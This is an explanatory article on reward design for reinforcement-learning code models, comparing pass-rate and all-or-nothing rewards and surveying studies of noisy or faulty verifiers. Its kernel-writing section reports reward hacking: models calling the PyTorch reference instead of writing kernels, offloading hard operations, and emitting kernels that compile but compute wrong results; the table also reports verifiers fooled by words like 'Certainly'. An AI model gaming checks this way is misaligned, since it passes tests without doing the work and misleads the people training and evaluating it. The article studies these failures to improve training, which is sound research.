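A pass-rate reward, which equals the share of tests a program passes, seems to be a simple defence against a faulty reference. If one of 20 expected outputs is wrong, a correct program fails that test and earns 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, but 0.95 under a pass-rate reward.

The defence is weaker than it looks, because a program that copies the reference's mistake earns 1 and still ranks above every correct program. Suppose a group has seven correct programs with rewards of 0.95 and one copy of the mistake with a reward of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the 0.05 difference cancels out. The faulty program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38 each, exactly as they would if the rewards were 1 and 0. RLOO, a related method, subtracts the mean reward of the other programs but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the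 advantages are only +0.05 and about −0.007.

Partial credit helps when no program copies the mistake. If one program is correct and the other seven pass half the tests, the correct one gets +2.65, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule the whole group would get 0. But a program that fails one ordinary test and matches the wrong output scores 0.95, the same as a correct program.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three models for 768 steps on problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, with 16 programs per problem. The table gives the average share of held-out problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

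| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

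For the first model under GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but this advantage later disappeared. With 16 attempts, the pass-rate reward did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with the pass-rate reward and switching to all-or-nothing after a third of training.

Li and colleagues looked for the reason in 392 tasks where none of the sampled programs passed every test. Partial credit should help most there, since the all-or-nothing rule gives no signal. They made one small training update on each task's group of programs and measured whether it made a known correct solution more likely. Overall it barely did, because some programs in a group pushed the model towards the solution and others pushed it away.

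A program can pass many tests with an approach that will never work. One task asks, for each number in a grid, for the product of all the others modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each number. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge integers made it time out, and it outscored a program with a better method and a small bug. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those needing a small repair and those with the wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of these the best-scoring program with the wrong approach beat the best-scoring repairable one. In 225 of the 392 tasks, the reward encouraged at least one wrong approach and discouraged at least one repairable program.

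These experiments didn't include deliberately wrong expected outputs, so they don't measure how well partial credit protects against a faulty reference. They do suggest that partial credit causes some harm when the reference is right. It seems better to keep the all-or-nothing rule and record the result of each test. If many programs pass the same 19 tests and fail the twentieth, a maintainer should check the twentieth.

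### What models exploited while learning to write kernels

When Baronio and colleagues trained models to write GPU kernels, they saw false acceptances shape a model's behaviour. The task asked for a new kernel, but smaller models frequently submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference instead. The outputs of such a program match the reference's because the reference produced them, so no tolerance or extra input would expose it.

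Standardising the rewards makes this worse. If a model can't yet write a working kernel, the only programs rewarded may be those that rely on the reference. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 programs per task in their simplest setup. If only one is rewarded, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so a single lucky shortcut strongly influences training.

The reward for speed adds to the incentive to cheat. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. A program that just calls PyTorch runs at about the same speed and scores about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that takes twice as long scores 0.8. Very large false speedups can also make the differences among other scores negligible. The softmax kernel with the false 283-fold speedup would score about 283. In a group with five genuine kernels that score 1.3 and ten failures, the genuine kernels would get advantages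 of −0.25 and the failures −0.26, so training would hardly distinguish them.

Switching to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, reduced the problem because that model could earn rewards legitimately. But on tasks that chain several operations, it still rewrote the easy ones and left the most compute-intensive one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave a reward of 0 to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations. They also had to fix KernelBench's harness, which reused output memory.

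When Baronio and colleagues gave programs partial credit for compiling or running, the models produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

### How much noise training can tolerate

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about noisy rewards, largely because they studied different kinds of noise. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effect of random errors from the sign of J. Under GRPO, the expected advantages of correct and wrong programs differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the share of wrong programs eventually shrinks to zero, and the noise only slows this. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. When Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random while training a small Qwen model on Python tasks, performance did change direction around J = 0.

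Reducing the share of wrong programs can take a long time, though. In the late stages of this model of training, cutting that share to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps if the check never rejects a correct program, and about a hundred times as many if it sometimes does. Real training runs stop well before that. At J = 0.3, the final scores were 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without noise.

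The formula could explain why the two kinds of error differ. Suppose 20% of programs are correct. With α = 10% and β = 60%, J/σ is about 0.82. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.3 but lowers J/σ to about 0.63, because false acceptances add more variation when most programs are wrong. Without any errors, J/σ would be 2.5.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of comparison errors and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its rate. The table gives results they report from teams led by Lv, Plesner and Egashira.

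| Team and task | Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lv, maths | Random flips on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips |
| Lv, maths | Random flips on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Plesner, code | Random flips of up to 15% of whole groups | Within 2 points of training without flips |
| Plesner, code | Random flips of 10% of individual programs | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
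| Egashira, arithmetic | Wrong answers accepted if they use the word "python" | 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error |
| Egashira, arithmetic | Wrong answers accepted if they open with "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |

The Llama result is a problem for the theory, which predicts that flipping 30% of verdicts should only slow learning, because J is still 0.4. Another team in the survey, led by El Mansouri, found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training settings also matter, since the team recovered about 6 points in a short test by restoring a standard limit on update size.

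Comparing rewards within a group helps explain Plesner's two results. If all the programs in a group are correct, flipping every verdict leaves the rewards equal, so the model doesn't change. Flipping one verdict in a group of eight correct programs gives that program an advantage of −2.65, although it is as correct as the others. Similarly, a wrong expected output that rejects every program mostly wastes the task, while a test that fails at random can train the model against correct programs.

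*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that random flips are the wrong model for rule-based checks, which give the same answer every time. Its experiments used wrong answers from a model as the reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on a maths benchmark fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, and was 9 points lower when all of them were supposed to be wrong. (In fact, 16.4% of those "wrong" answers turned out to be correct.)

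*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used fixed errors, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the references replaced, even though these errors should be especially harmful because the model already tends to make them. Qwen models tolerated 70% on maths and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems. On maths, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. Its training reward was therefore nearly the same however many references were wrong, which makes a rising reward poor evidence that the references are correct.

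The harm a wrong reference does also depends on what the model can produce. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can generate a matching answer and inactive if it can't. For code, a corrupted digit in one recorded output would normally be inactive, since no reasonable solution would print it. A reference with a common programming mistake is more dangerous, because some candidates will contain the same mistake and receive the reward.

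Most of these experiments planted the errors, but two in the survey, listed under Xu and Zhang, used errors already present in the checks. In the Xu study, repairing a maths checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In the Zhang study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2. The model apparently found nothing in those tests to exploit. The Zhang study also inspected programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones, and only about half were wrong.
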